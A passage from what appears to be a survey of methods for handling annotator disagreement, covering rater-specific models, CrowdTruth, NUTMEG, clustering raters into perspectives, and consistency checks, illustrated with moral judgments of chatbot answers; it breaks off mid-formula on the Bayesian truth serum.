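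Lourie and colleagues also made a dataset of simpler dilemmas, in which five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical of two actions. All five thought it was worse to tell a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. But Lourie and colleagues had first vetted the workers with MACE, which scores them by their agreement with one another. If this removed any dissenters, the dataset understates how divided the workers were, and soft targets can't recover the missing views.

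### A separate prediction for each rater

A label distribution shows that three of ten raters disagreed with the rest on a question, but not whether the same three disagreed every time. Rater-specific models also use information about which raters disagreed.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built an early model that predicts each rater's label separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled as hateful or not, with about three raters per post. A language model called BERT converts each post into a list of numbers, and a separate final layer for each rater uses these numbers to predict that rater's label. BERT is trained on all the raters' labels, while each final layer is trained only on the labels of its own rater.

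The majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the raters' majority label better than a model trained on majority labels did. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flagged posts that are hateful, was 59.5, compared with 57.3. Training 18 separate models gave only 53.5, presumably because some raters had labelled too few posts. The spread of the 18 predictions also showed where raters disagreed better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

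The advantage was less clear on a dataset of Reddit posts labeled for emotion by 82 raters. The rater-specific model did better on two emotions and worse on four. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the model did better on four and worse on two. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

Ren and colleagues took a similar approach to moral language, using the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and its 23 trained raters. For each of the five foundations, they predicted whether a given rater would mark a tweet as expressing the virtue, the vice or neither. They compared three models:

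- Plain BERT makes the same prediction for every rater.
- The bias-only model calculates a score for each of the three labels, then adds a fixed amount per rater and label. A rater who often marks harm gets a higher score for harm on every tweet. This takes only 69 extra numbers.
- The linear model gives each rater their own weights for 256 features of the tweet, so two raters can respond differently to the same content.

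The table gives the models' macro F1 scores on tweets that weren't in the training data. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels so that the common label "neither" doesn't dominate.

| Foundation | Plain BERT | Bias-only | Linear | Gain from plain BERT to linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
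| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

A rise of 10.2 points is substantial, although plain BERT is at a disadvantage because it gives every rater the same prediction for a tweet. When two raters disagree, it must be wrong about at least one of them. In the running example, such a model could predict at most 340 of the 400 labels correctly, while a rater-specific model could predict all 400. The improvement shows that the raters' differences were regular enough for a model to learn.

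Some of these differences may be shallow. When Ren and colleagues replaced the bias-only model's learned numbers with a simple measure of how often each rater used each label, relative to the overall rate, the model performed about as well. The first four points of improvement may therefore mostly reflect that some raters mark moral content more readily than others. The linear model's further six points suggest that raters also responded differently to particular content.

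The raters didn't all label the same tweets, and some groups had none in common. A rater's layer may therefore have learned something about the topics the rater saw, as well as how the rater judges them. Ren and colleagues partly address this by comparing raters who saw similar tweets. Two of them leaned towards marking harm and away from marking care, but in opposite directions on fairness. The difference on fairness is hard to explain by topic.

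### Careless labels stay in the data too

Keeping every label also means keeping labels from people who didn't read the item. If two raters who answer by coin toss join the panel in the running example, the average share who condemn a clearly unacceptable answer falls from 100% to 92%. A model trained on these shares would predict that one person in 12 thinks a chatbot should help someone poison a neighbour. A rater-specific model limits this damage because it can model each careless rater separately, but it doesn't show whose predictions to ignore.

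*CrowdTruth* is a set of quality scores that tries to solve this problem without treating all disagreement as error. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, argue that careless workers shouldn't make a clear item look ambiguous, and ambiguous items shouldn't make good workers look careless. Their method scores items, workers and labels from 0 to 1. All the scores start at 1, and each is a weight in calculating the others, so the method recalculates them until they stop changing. When each worker chooses one label per item, the first two scores are:

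item quality = the share of pairs of workers who agree on the item, with more weight for pairs of high-quality workers

worker quality = (average agreement with each other worker) × (average similarity to the other workers' combined labels)

Both averages in worker quality give more weight to high-quality items. The third score, label quality, measures how consistently workers apply a label. Without it, for simplicity, the running example gives these results:

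| What the method scores | Quality |
|---|---|
| A clear answer | 1.00 |
| A disputed answer | 0.66 |
| Each of the seven | 0.88 |
| Each dissenter | 0.46 |
| An extra rater who tosses a coin, scored against these ten | about 0.28 |

CrowdTruth separates the dissenters from the coin-tosser, which match rates couldn't do. But it still rates the dissenters well below the majority, because worker quality is a measure of agreement. A disputed answer has a quality of 0.53 in the first round, when 24 of the 45 pairs agree. This rises to 0.66 as the dissenters lose weight, so the method treats the answer as less ambiguous than the votes suggest. The weighted share of workers who chose "acceptable" is 18% instead of 30%, about the same as if we weighted the votes by match rate.

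The allowance for ambiguity is also limited. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) explains that a worker's penalty is lower when ten workers split evenly. But if the workers have equal weight, 20 of the 45 pairs of workers still agree, so the item counts 44% as much as a unanimous one. Dumitrache and colleagues say that agreement between workers can help identify "communities of thought". But a worker's score averages over everyone, so it doesn't show that the three dissenters always agree with each other.

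Fleisig and colleagues concede that perspectivist methods will have limited use unless researchers can maintain quality without discarding disagreement. They recommend checks that don't compare raters' opinions on disputed items, such as clear control items, repeated items and several rounds of qualification tasks. In the running example, researchers could use these checks to remove the coin-tossers and then keep every label from the other ten.

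### Three or four labels give a poor estimate

A label distribution's accuracy depends on the sample of raters. If 70% of a large population would call an answer unacceptable, the share of a random sample of n people who say so has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n).

| Raters per answer | Standard error | Chance that all the raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 percentage points | 37% |
| 4 | 23 | 25% |
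| 8 | 16 | 6% |
| 10 | 14 | 3% |
| 50 | 6 | less than 0.1% |

With three raters, more than a third of these disputed answers would look unanimous. Getting within 5 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time would take about 320 raters per answer. Most tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus have three or four raters.

Having only a few labels per answer matters less for training than it seems. Cross-entropy is a sum of the label shares with fixed weights, so errors in the observed shares cancel out on average. If a model sees 1,000 similar answers with three labels each, it can still learn that about 70% of people object to them, even though three labels are too few to estimate the share for any one answer well.

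Small samples are more of a problem for testing. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions that score models by the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and observed shares. On a scale from 0 to 2, a model that correctly predicts a 70% share would still be 0.41 away from the labels of three raters on average. Lourie and colleagues' estimate of the best possible score shows how much of a model's loss is unavoidable.

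Combining labels cancels out errors only if the raters are a random sample of the people whose views matter. Fleisig and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers in the US are disproportionately young and white, and that a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset. Collecting more labels from the same workers would make the estimate more precise but no more representative.

### A consistent pattern may not be a moral view

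Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement is "a learnable feature instead of annotation noise". This doesn't quite follow, because some careless behaviour, such as marking every tweet "neither", is also very easy for a model to learn.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) examines disagreement among raters who judge whether one sentence follows from another. It separates variation in the labels into differences between items, differences between raters, and particular raters' reactions to particular items. It finds predictable patterns in these reactions, so the disagreement isn't just random error. But raters who misunderstand the instructions can also produce predictable patterns.

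Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan workers who seemed to mislabel images because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. Similarly, a rater who takes "acceptable" to mean "legal" could disagree with the others on hundreds of moral items while sharing their values.

Ren and colleagues didn't have the raters' political views or their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, so they couldn't test whether the learned patterns match either. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes another option, a proposal to have raters explain their labels in an extra round so that researchers can separate misreadings from different perspectives. Perspectivists can accept this, because removing a label that the rater would withdraw doesn't suppress anyone's view.

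### A product still has to act

A chatbot must either answer a request or refuse it, even if its developers know that people are split 70/30. Ren and colleagues tried to get a single label for each tweet by averaging the predictions for all 23 raters. When scored against the corpus's aggregated labels, the bias-only model did about as well as plain BERT, but the linear model did substantially worse. The researchers admit that their approach lacks "a strong mechanism for producing high-quality aggregated predictions", although many applications need one label.

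They attribute the drop partly to asking for predictions about tweets unlike any that a given rater had labelled. The comparison is also a bit unfair to the linear model, because its prediction averages over 23 raters, while the aggregated label usually comes from the three or four who labelled the tweet. The two could differ even if the model predicted every rater perfectly.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recommend combining the predictions only when someone needs a decision. A content-moderation system could then send posts with divided predictions to a human moderator. The researchers also suggest running MACE on the predicted labels to account for how trustworthy each rater is. For moral verdicts, this could recreate the problem with running MACE on real labels, because it would also treat a predicted dissent as a guess.

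Fleisig and colleagues point out that a system that writes text can sometimes avoid the conflict between raters. If one rater prefers an answer because it isn't discriminatory and another prefers a different answer because it is short, a short answer that isn't discriminatory may satisfy both. This won't help if they disagree about whether the chatbot should answer at all. A developer could instead tailor answers to each user's views or to each group of users. But Fleisig and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce misinformation users already believe, and developers would still have to decide when personalisation is appropriate.

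Knowing the split gives a developer more choice. An app for children might refuse any request that at least 30% of people find unacceptable, while a tool for novelists might refuse only those that at least 90% do. The first would refuse the disputed requests in the running example and the second would allow them. Neither developer could apply such a rule with majority labels alone. But even with the full distribution, they would still have to decide where to set the threshold and whether to count everyone's objection equally.

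## One correct answer for each group of raters

Keeping every label preserves the dissenters' views but also the careless raters' labels. MACE and Dawid–Skene remove careless labels but treat dissent as error. A compromise is to infer a separate set of hidden correct labels for each group of raters. The three dissenters in the running example could then be right by their own group's standard, while a rater who tossed a coin would still be unreliable by either group's standard.

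"Correct" here means only that an answer matches a group's consensus. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, call this an "intersubjective truth" and point out that several can exist when subgroups hold incompatible views. Someone who believes in a single moral truth can therefore use the method and still think that one of the groups is mistaken.

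### How NUTMEG works

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE to several groups of raters. The researcher assigns every rater to a group, for example by age, and each item has a separate hidden correct label for each group. As in MACE, each rater has a competence and a guessing habit, but a rater who isn't guessing gives their own group's correct label. The groups share no parameters, so fitting the model amounts to running MACE on each group separately.

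Suppose the researcher in the running example knows which three raters dissent and puts them in their own group. The seven agree with one another on all 40 answers, as do the three, so all ten get a competence of 1. Each disputed answer gets two labels, "unacceptable" for the seven and "acceptable" for the three. A coin-tosser who joined either group would match its labels about half the time and get a competence near zero.

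NUTMEG can also fill in a label for a group that never saw an item. It averages that group's answers on other items that the remaining groups labelled the same way. This can produce very poor estimates for moral questions. If only the seven label a new answer and call it unacceptable, NUTMEG uses the 30 earlier answers they called unacceptable. The dissenters accepted 20 of those, so NUTMEG gives a 67% probability that they would accept the new one, even if that answer helps someone poison a neighbour. Ivey and colleagues describe this step as optional and left it out when they trained models on real data.

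### How well it did in tests

Ivey and colleagues first simulated 150 raters, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Five raters labelled each of 500 items, choosing between two possible labels. The two groups held opposite views on the divisive items and the same view on the rest. The researchers varied the share of divisive items from 0 to 100% and the average rate of guessing from 0 to 25%.

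Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE give only one label per item, so they can't be right for both groups when the groups have different answers. As the share of divisive items rose, these methods stayed accurate for the majority but became less accurate for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A researcher using MACE could therefore mistake competent but divided raters for poor ones.

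The artificial raters behaved exactly as the model assumes, as they did in Hovy and colleagues' simulations of MACE. The researchers knew everyone's group, and no rater sincerely disagreed with their own group. The simulation shows that NUTMEG works if the groups are right, but it doesn't test what happens if they are wrong.

Even with the right groups, the minority has few labels. If each item's five raters are a random sample of the 150, about 32% of items get no minority rater and another 42% get only one. When there is only one, no other minority rater can correct a mistake on that item. This may partly explain why NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they almost never did.

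A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with the groups disagreeing on 20% of items and raters guessing 10% of the time on average. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, NUTMEG recovered its views with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. Copying the majority's correct labels would have scored 80%, since the groups agreed on the other items. When the minority made up 10% of the raters, NUTMEG needed more than fifteen labels per item to reach 92%. This is expected because about 16% of items have no minority rater in the first case, and about 19% still have none in the second case with fifteen labels. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that enough people from each group label the items, instead of just collecting more labels.

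They then used real politeness and offensiveness labels for texts from POPQUORN, a dataset that records raters' demographics. They ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education, leaving out groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels. They trained a language model to predict the labels NUTMEG inferred for each group, then compared its predictions with the label distribution of new raters from the same group.

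For politeness, this model did better than models trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every rater's labels separately. Even majority voting often did better than no aggregation, which is some evidence that leaving careless labels in the data does harm. For offensiveness, the methods didn't differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think this is because the groups didn't differ systematically. In the examples they read, they found that some raters might object to an encouraging remark because it contained vulgar language, while others might excuse an unkind one as sarcasm. People of the same age or race can disagree about both kinds of remark.

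### Dissent inside a known group

NUTMEG takes the groups as given, so its results depend on how the researcher draws them. The table shows the results for the running example if the researcher has to guess the groups. As before, the estimates use maximum likelihood without priors.

| How the researcher groups the ten raters | Inferred label for a disputed answer | Competence of the dissenters | Competence of the other seven |
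|---|---|---|---|
| One group (MACE) | Unacceptable | 1/3 | 1 |
| The seven and the three | One label each way | 1 | 1 |
| Two groups of five, with two dissenters in one and one in the other | Unacceptable for both groups | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two groups of five, with all three dissenters in one | One label each way | 1 | 1 for five of them, 1/3 for two |
| Ten groups of one | Each rater's own label | Can't be estimated | Can't be estimated |

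In the third row, the grouping is unrelated to the disagreement, and NUTMEG gives the same answer as MACE. This could easily happen if the groups are men and women and moral views don't differ by gender. In the fourth row, the dissenters are a majority of their group, so NUTMEG treats two attentive raters from the larger camp as guessing most of the time. With ten groups, NUTMEG can't find any rater wrong, because each rater's group has no one else to compare them with.

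Ivey and colleagues ran the model once per demographic category, which can also produce contradictory estimates for the same person. A dissenter might appear fully competent when raters are grouped by age but appear to be mostly guessing when they are grouped by education. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups contain more variation than their model allows, and that demographics explain much of the disagreement in some datasets and little in others. They also note that anyone who collects personal data has a duty to store it responsibly.

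Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, give a good example of dissent inside a known group. They analysed 19 votes in the US Senate on issues of interest to the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. Their method looked only at the votes and found four groups, which turned out to follow party lines:

| Group | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 30 | 0 | 0 |
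| Moderate Democrats | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate Republicans | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Conservative Republicans | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The two Democratic groups took opposite positions on five issues, and the two Republican groups on three. A model with one answer key per party would treat the larger faction's votes as the party's view and the smaller faction's as errors, even though senators don't usually vote at random. Party membership is about as good as group labels get, and age or education would presumably be a worse guide to someone's views on a moral question.

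### Finding the groups in the labels

A researcher can instead look for groups of raters who give similar labels. This works for datasets with no demographic information, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that people of the same age or gender think alike.

Mueller and Veinott do this with a form of expectation–maximisation. The algorithm assigns people to groups at random, then works out the answer key that best fits each group, moves people to the group whose key fits them best, and repeats these last two steps. In the version they used for the Senate, members depart from their group's key on about 5% of questions. To choose the number of groups, they repeat the procedure with more and more groups and keep the result that scores best on a measure that rewards a good fit and penalises every extra answer key. In the running example, the procedure would separate the seven from the three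 without any information about who they are.

Romney and colleagues had found no coherent shared beliefs in the Guatemalan interviews about hot and cold remedies. Mueller and Veinott also reanalysed these interviews and found two groups, which mostly agreed about 13 of the 27 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. For those 14, one group tended to recommend hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, and the other group did the opposite. The correlations between contagion and hot treatment were 0.79 and −0.85, respectively.

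This is persuasive because the women rated contagion in a separate question that wasn't used to form the groups. Careless answers wouldn't have followed such a rule. Group membership was also related to age and number of children.

Cultural consensus theory itself now allows several answer keys. According to Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, Anders and Batchelder introduced this for yes-or-no questions in 2012. The 2014 paper extends it to answers on a continuous scale. Each person belongs to one culture, each culture has its own key, and the correlation between any two people's answers is a product of three terms:

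correlation between i and j = (i with i's key) × (j with j's key) × (i's key with j's key)

If everyone shares a key, the last term is always 1, and a single factor explains the pattern of agreement. More keys normally produce more large eigenvalues. The researcher counts these to get a rough number of cultures, fits models with similar numbers, and simulates data from each model. The researcher then keeps the smallest number of cultures that reproduces the eigenvalues of the real data. In a test with 60 simulated people from three cultures, the model assigned everyone to the right culture. When Anders and colleagues set the model to four cultures, it assigned no one to the fourth.

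This procedure covers all the large eigenvalues, which matters because the shortcut of checking whether the first is at least three times the second can miss a split. In the Senate data, the first was 25 times the second, although the chamber was bitterly divided. Two camps that vote against each other lie at opposite ends of a single factor, so only the negative loadings revealed the division. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses the ratio to test whether four characters played by a language model share one culture. It also reports how often the characters disagree, which would expose opposing camps.

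Anders and colleagues warn that the eigenvalues may not reveal a culture that is much smaller than the largest one or has a very similar key. They report recovering cultures of only six people who answered 30 questions, but the running example has just three dissenters. The two camps' keys in that example have a correlation of 0.33, which would rise if the researcher added more questions with clear answers.

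### When a cluster isn't a perspective

Raters can also resemble one another for reasons that have nothing to do with their values. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cluster raters by agreement and interpret the clusters as perspectives. They used 40 datasets in 18 languages, with labels for sentiment, emotion and hate speech. For tasks with one label per item, their method has four steps:

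1. Calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the items both labelled, and use 1 minus kappa as the distance between them.
2. Sort the raters into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together. The number of clusters is the smallest number of labels any item has, usually three.
3. Give each item the majority label within each cluster, with an extra rater to break ties.
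4. Train a model on the clusters' labels and take a majority vote of the clusters' predictions.

The number of clusters therefore depends on how many labels the researchers could afford, not on how many views the raters hold. If we ask for three clusters in the running example, the algorithm has to split one of the two camps, although its members agree. On the disputed answers, "unacceptable" gets two of the three votes if the algorithm splits the majority, but "acceptable" gets two if it splits the dissenters, even though seven of the ten raters chose "unacceptable".

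Careless raters can have the same effect. Suppose three raters who answer by tossing a coin join the panel. Their kappa with everyone, including each other, is about zero. K-means needs coordinates, and if we use each rater's distances to the others, these three get similar coordinates because they are about equally far from everybody. They form the third cluster and get the deciding vote on every disputed answer. Belay and colleagues have no step for removing such raters, although they list poor work as a possible source of disagreement.

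Their results don't show whether the clusters reflect real perspectives, because they scored the models against the majority label. The improvements also look larger than they are. On three of the 15 datasets with clustered raters, the model trained on majority votes did almost exactly as well as giving every text the most common label. One was the Gab hate-speech data, where its macro F1 was 47.4 and the best clustered model's was 73.6. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had trained a model on majority labels for the same posts, and it did learn to find hateful ones, so part of the gap probably comes from a baseline that failed to train.

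Running NUTMEG on the clusters would help identify some careless raters. Raters who answer at random don't agree with each other, so a cluster of them would get competences near zero. NUTMEG can also detect a cluster of people who always click "acceptable", if there are enough items. Under its assumptions, a group's correct labels are likely to vary, so a fixed guessing habit explains their answers better than an answer key that is always "acceptable". Mueller and Veinott's model doesn't include guessing habits, so it could give these people their own answer key.

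Neither model would catch three accounts running the same script if the script varies its labels from item to item. The accounts agree perfectly, so NUTMEG would give them a competence of 1 and treat the script's output as their group's moral view. Gold questions with clear answers would usually expose the scripted accounts, while the dissenters would pass. It therefore makes sense to screen raters on clear items first and then look for groups among those who remain.

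Raters who copied their answers from the same chatbot might still pass that screening and form a very coherent group. To rule this out, a researcher would need evidence beyond the labels, as Mueller and Veinott had with the contagion ratings. For example, the researcher could ask raters about their religion or general moral principles and check whether these answers fit the groups. A poor fit wouldn't prove that a group was careless, since the researcher may have asked the wrong questions, but it would be a reason not to call the group a perspective yet.

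## Scoring raters without an answer key

Models with several answer keys still score raters by agreement, so their scores don't show whether someone who is alone in holding a view is careful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge raters without treating any group's verdict as correct. They can check whether a rater's labels are consistent with each other, ask for reasons, or pay raters in a way that makes honesty their best strategy.

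To test these methods, we can compare the dissenter in the running example with three other raters. One tosses a coin for every answer, one always clicks "acceptable", and one reads every answer carefully but consistently takes "acceptable" to mean "legal". A good method would keep the dissenter and flag the other three.

### Asking the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who choose the better of two answers from a language model, where there is often no correct choice. A company can have an expert label some of the same items and count how often the rater agrees with the expert. It can also slip some items in twice and count how often the rater makes the same choice both times, which the paper calls self-consistency monitoring.

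In their model, a rater treats each item carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Even a careful rater gives a different label the second time with probability δ/2. This gives:

P(rater's two labels match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

P(rater matches the expert) = 1/2 + ηc̄/2

Here c̄ measures how strongly careful raters and the expert agree. It is the average over all items of 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2), where p is the probability that a careful rater chooses the first answer and p_e is the same probability for the expert. For a single item, this expression equals 1 if both are certain to choose the same answer and 0 if either is equally likely to choose either answer.

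The two formulas differ only in the number that multiplies η, and the method with the larger number gives more information per item. Self-consistency therefore estimates quality better than the expert when 1 − δ is greater than c̄, and worse when it is smaller. Liu and colleagues' lower bounds on the estimation error follow the same pattern. With n test items, the bounds are proportional to 1/((1 − δ)√n) for self-consistency and 1/(c̄√n) for the expert.

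Suppose a company draws both its rater and its expert from the ten people in the running example. On clear answers, c is 1. On disputed ones, it is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the average is 0.58. If careful raters change 5% of their labels on a second look, 1 − δ is 0.9. For a rater who is careful 90% of the time, 100 test items then give these results:

| Test | Multiplier of η | Standard error of the estimate of η |
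|---|---|---|
| Expert, half the items disputed | 0.58 | 15 percentage points |
| Repeated items | 0.90 | 7 |
| Expert, clear items only | 1.00 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many labels an expert would have to check in four real datasets. In three of them, most comparisons were close calls, and the expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce the error to a reasonable level. These estimates are for an ideal test based on the true probability of each preference, so a real expert would presumably need more. The fourth dataset had mostly clear comparisons and required far fewer checks.

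These figures understate the problem for dissenters. Under the model, a careful label is a random draw from the population, so every careful rater is sometimes in the minority, but the dissenters are in the minority on the same 20 answers every time. An expert who shares the majority's views matches a dissenter on only half of the 40 answers, which gives an estimate of η = 0. Checking more answers would make the company surer of this mistake. With repeated items, a dissenter with stable views gets η = 1.

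A rater who always clicks "acceptable" also gets η = 1. The model doesn't allow for this rater because it assumes that careless raters answer at random. One solution is to swap the buttons the second time, or to ask whether the answer is *un*acceptable, so that a rater who always clicks in the same place contradicts themselves. When raters compare two answers, swapping the answers' positions has the same effect. A rater who takes "acceptable" to mean "legal" will still pass all these tests.

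Liu and colleagues also study how a company should pay raters based on their match rate. The company loses something because it can't observe quality directly. With n test items, this loss shrinks like 1/√(n log n) if the company pays an all-or-nothing bonus and like 1/n if pay rises in proportion to the match rate, so proportional pay is better when n is large. But raters in this model choose only how often to be careful. Real raters who found out about the scheme could earn the full amount by always clicking "acceptable", or by writing down their earlier answers.

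### Questions whose answers should fit together

Researchers can also ask several questions about one item and check whether the answers are consistent. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a tweet used derogatory language or incited violence, and whether it targeted a demographic group. The researchers defined a tweet that did both as hateful. The workers then judged whether the tweet was hateful.

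Workers can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. Rahman and colleagues found that workers' final verdicts fitted their earlier answers for 94.5% of 4,999 tweets, and they discarded the other 274. Agreement between workers was much lower, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.16. The rarity of hateful tweets explains part of the low kappa, but the workers still agreed only 72% of the time.

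This check can catch people who misread the task. In about half of the discarded tweets, a worker had called the tweet hateful but failed to identify hateful language, a target group or both. Some workers marked pornography as hateful. But the check requires a written definition to compare the verdict with. For a personal moral verdict, it isn't clear which combinations of answers are contradictory. A rater can coherently say that an honest remark will hurt someone and that making it is acceptable.

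### Predicting a rater from ten labels

*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues, 2024) checks each rater's consistency across different items, so no one has to label anything twice. The researchers showed a language model, Mistral-7B, ten social media comments with one rater's labels ("offensive" or "non-offensive"), then asked it to predict that rater's labels for other comments. If the predictions' F1 score was below 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, they treated the rater as inconsistent and removed them.

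Dutta and colleagues then combined the remaining labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and Independents, and tested how well Mistral could predict each group's combined labels. For comparison, they repeated this after removing raters with low CrowdTruth scores, which are based on a weighted measure of agreement.

| Dataset | Raters ARTICLE kept | Groups' F1 after ARTICLE | Groups' F1 after CrowdTruth |
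|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity Ratings (a sample of 20,000 comments) | about 70% | 0.67–0.70 | 0.64–0.67 |
| VOICED (2,338 YouTube comments) | about 55% | 0.56–0.62 | 0.44–0.45 |

ARTICLE did better for all three groups in both datasets. But Mistral was used both to select the raters and in the final test. Removing raters whose labels Mistral predicts poorly will make the remaining labels easier for it to predict, whether or not they are better. ARTICLE also removed about 30% of the raters from one dataset and 45% from the other, which is a lot if the aim is to preserve unusual perspectives, though more than 80% of the comments remained.

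The removed raters may not all have been inconsistent. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a rater who labelled two comments differently, although both opposed government control of abortion. The rater found the first comment offensive, but it also expressed doubts about abortion and called the "rioting" ridiculous. The rater didn't mind the second, which called supporters of a ban "right wing religious fringe crazies". Someone who strongly supports abortion rights might well give both labels. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ARTICLE can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency.

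Other ratings are harder to defend. One rater found "Can't wait to see you guys" offensive but a sexual remark inoffensive. Two more raters objected to a harmless comment and accepted one containing a racial slur. These raters may have been careless, but they may also have read the scale upside down. A more capable language model might learn the reversed pattern from ten examples and keep these raters.

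ARTICLE and CrowdTruth often select different raters for removal. Dutta and colleagues compared their lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of raters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.40 for Toxicity Ratings and 0.16 to 0.20 for VOICED, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 between lists from different language models. The language models' lists contained the raters who scored below the median, which is about half of all raters. If CrowdTruth's lists were also that long, two unrelated lists would have a similarity of about 0.33, so the overlap between the two methods would be close to chance for Toxicity Ratings and below chance for VOICED.

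The threshold of 0.45 is also too low to exclude raters who answer by coin toss. Raters in the first dataset rated sets of 20 comments, which leaves ten for the test. If the model predicts "offensive" half the time, a rater who tosses a coin has about a 55% chance of passing. A longer test raises that chance, because the rater's F1 tends towards 0.5.

If the model learns the dissenter's view from the ten examples, it can predict the dissenter's other labels well. If it learns nothing and predicts the majority's verdicts, the dissenter's F1 for "unacceptable" in the running example is 0.5, while the coin-tosser's is 0.6. So ARTICLE may still favour raters with conventional views, because a language model can predict their labels without learning anything about them.

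### Asking raters for their reasons

A rater's explanation can reveal whether they misread the item. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used explanations in *VariErr NLI* to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four raters read 500 pairs of English sentences and judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 labels in total.

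At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons without the names of who wrote them. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error for an item only if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reason.

In one item, the first sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said that they could cost as much as $5. One rater labeled this a contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". When shown the label and explanation again, the same rater rejected the label, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three raters still accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted the label as an error because the only rater who had given it later rejected it.

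| Labels kept | Share of reasons kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors still accepted their reasons | 89% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those whose reasons at least two of the other three accepted | 83% | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Removing reasons that their own authors rejected raised agreement considerably, but many items still had more than one label. This suggests that only some of the original disagreement was error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses this dataset because its second round lets researchers compare raters with themselves as well as with each other.

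The number of people who chose a label only moderately predicted whether it was an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels from most to least suspicious and scored the rankings by average precision, which would be 100 if every error came first. A random order scored 14.7. Ranking labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them scored 32.5, and ranking them by GPT-4's judgments of the reasons scored 31.3. Ranking them by the other raters' judgments of the reasons scored 46.5.

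The same procedure would probably work well for a rater who takes "acceptable" to mean "legal". A researcher could spot the mistake if the rater wrote "this isn't against the law", and reading other people's reasons might lead the rater to correct it. Raters who toss a coin or always click the same answer would have to invent reasons or get a chatbot to write them. Someone who doesn't read the items could also approve everything in the second round, and then none of their labels would count as errors.

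A dissenter who stands by their reasons keeps their labels. But in the second round they also learn that most people disagree, and they may give in without being convinced. Requiring approval from the other raters is riskier. Suppose four random people from the running example judge a disputed answer and accept only reasons for their own verdict. A dissenter would have an 8% chance of getting approval from at least two of the other three. Dissenters can get approval more often if raters judge whether a reason makes sense rather than whether they agree with it, but that may be difficult on a moral question the raters care about.

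Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the method only on English sentence pairs, where people can often point to a word that someone misread. The method is also slow. Each person spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes of work per item.

### Paying for honest answers

Repeated items and explanations can't show whether raters say what they think. A rater might think a harsh joke is acceptable but call it unacceptable because the researchers seem to want that answer. *Peer prediction* tries to remove the incentive to misreport by paying raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) explains that one version from 2005 requires whoever runs the survey to know beforehand what respondents believe about each other.

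The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec had introduced a year earlier in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), doesn't need this information. Each rater gives a label and also predicts what share of the other raters will choose each label. The method rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. A rater who chooses label k gets:

score = ln(x̄_k/ȳ_k) + α Σ_m x̄_m ln(y_m/x̄_m)

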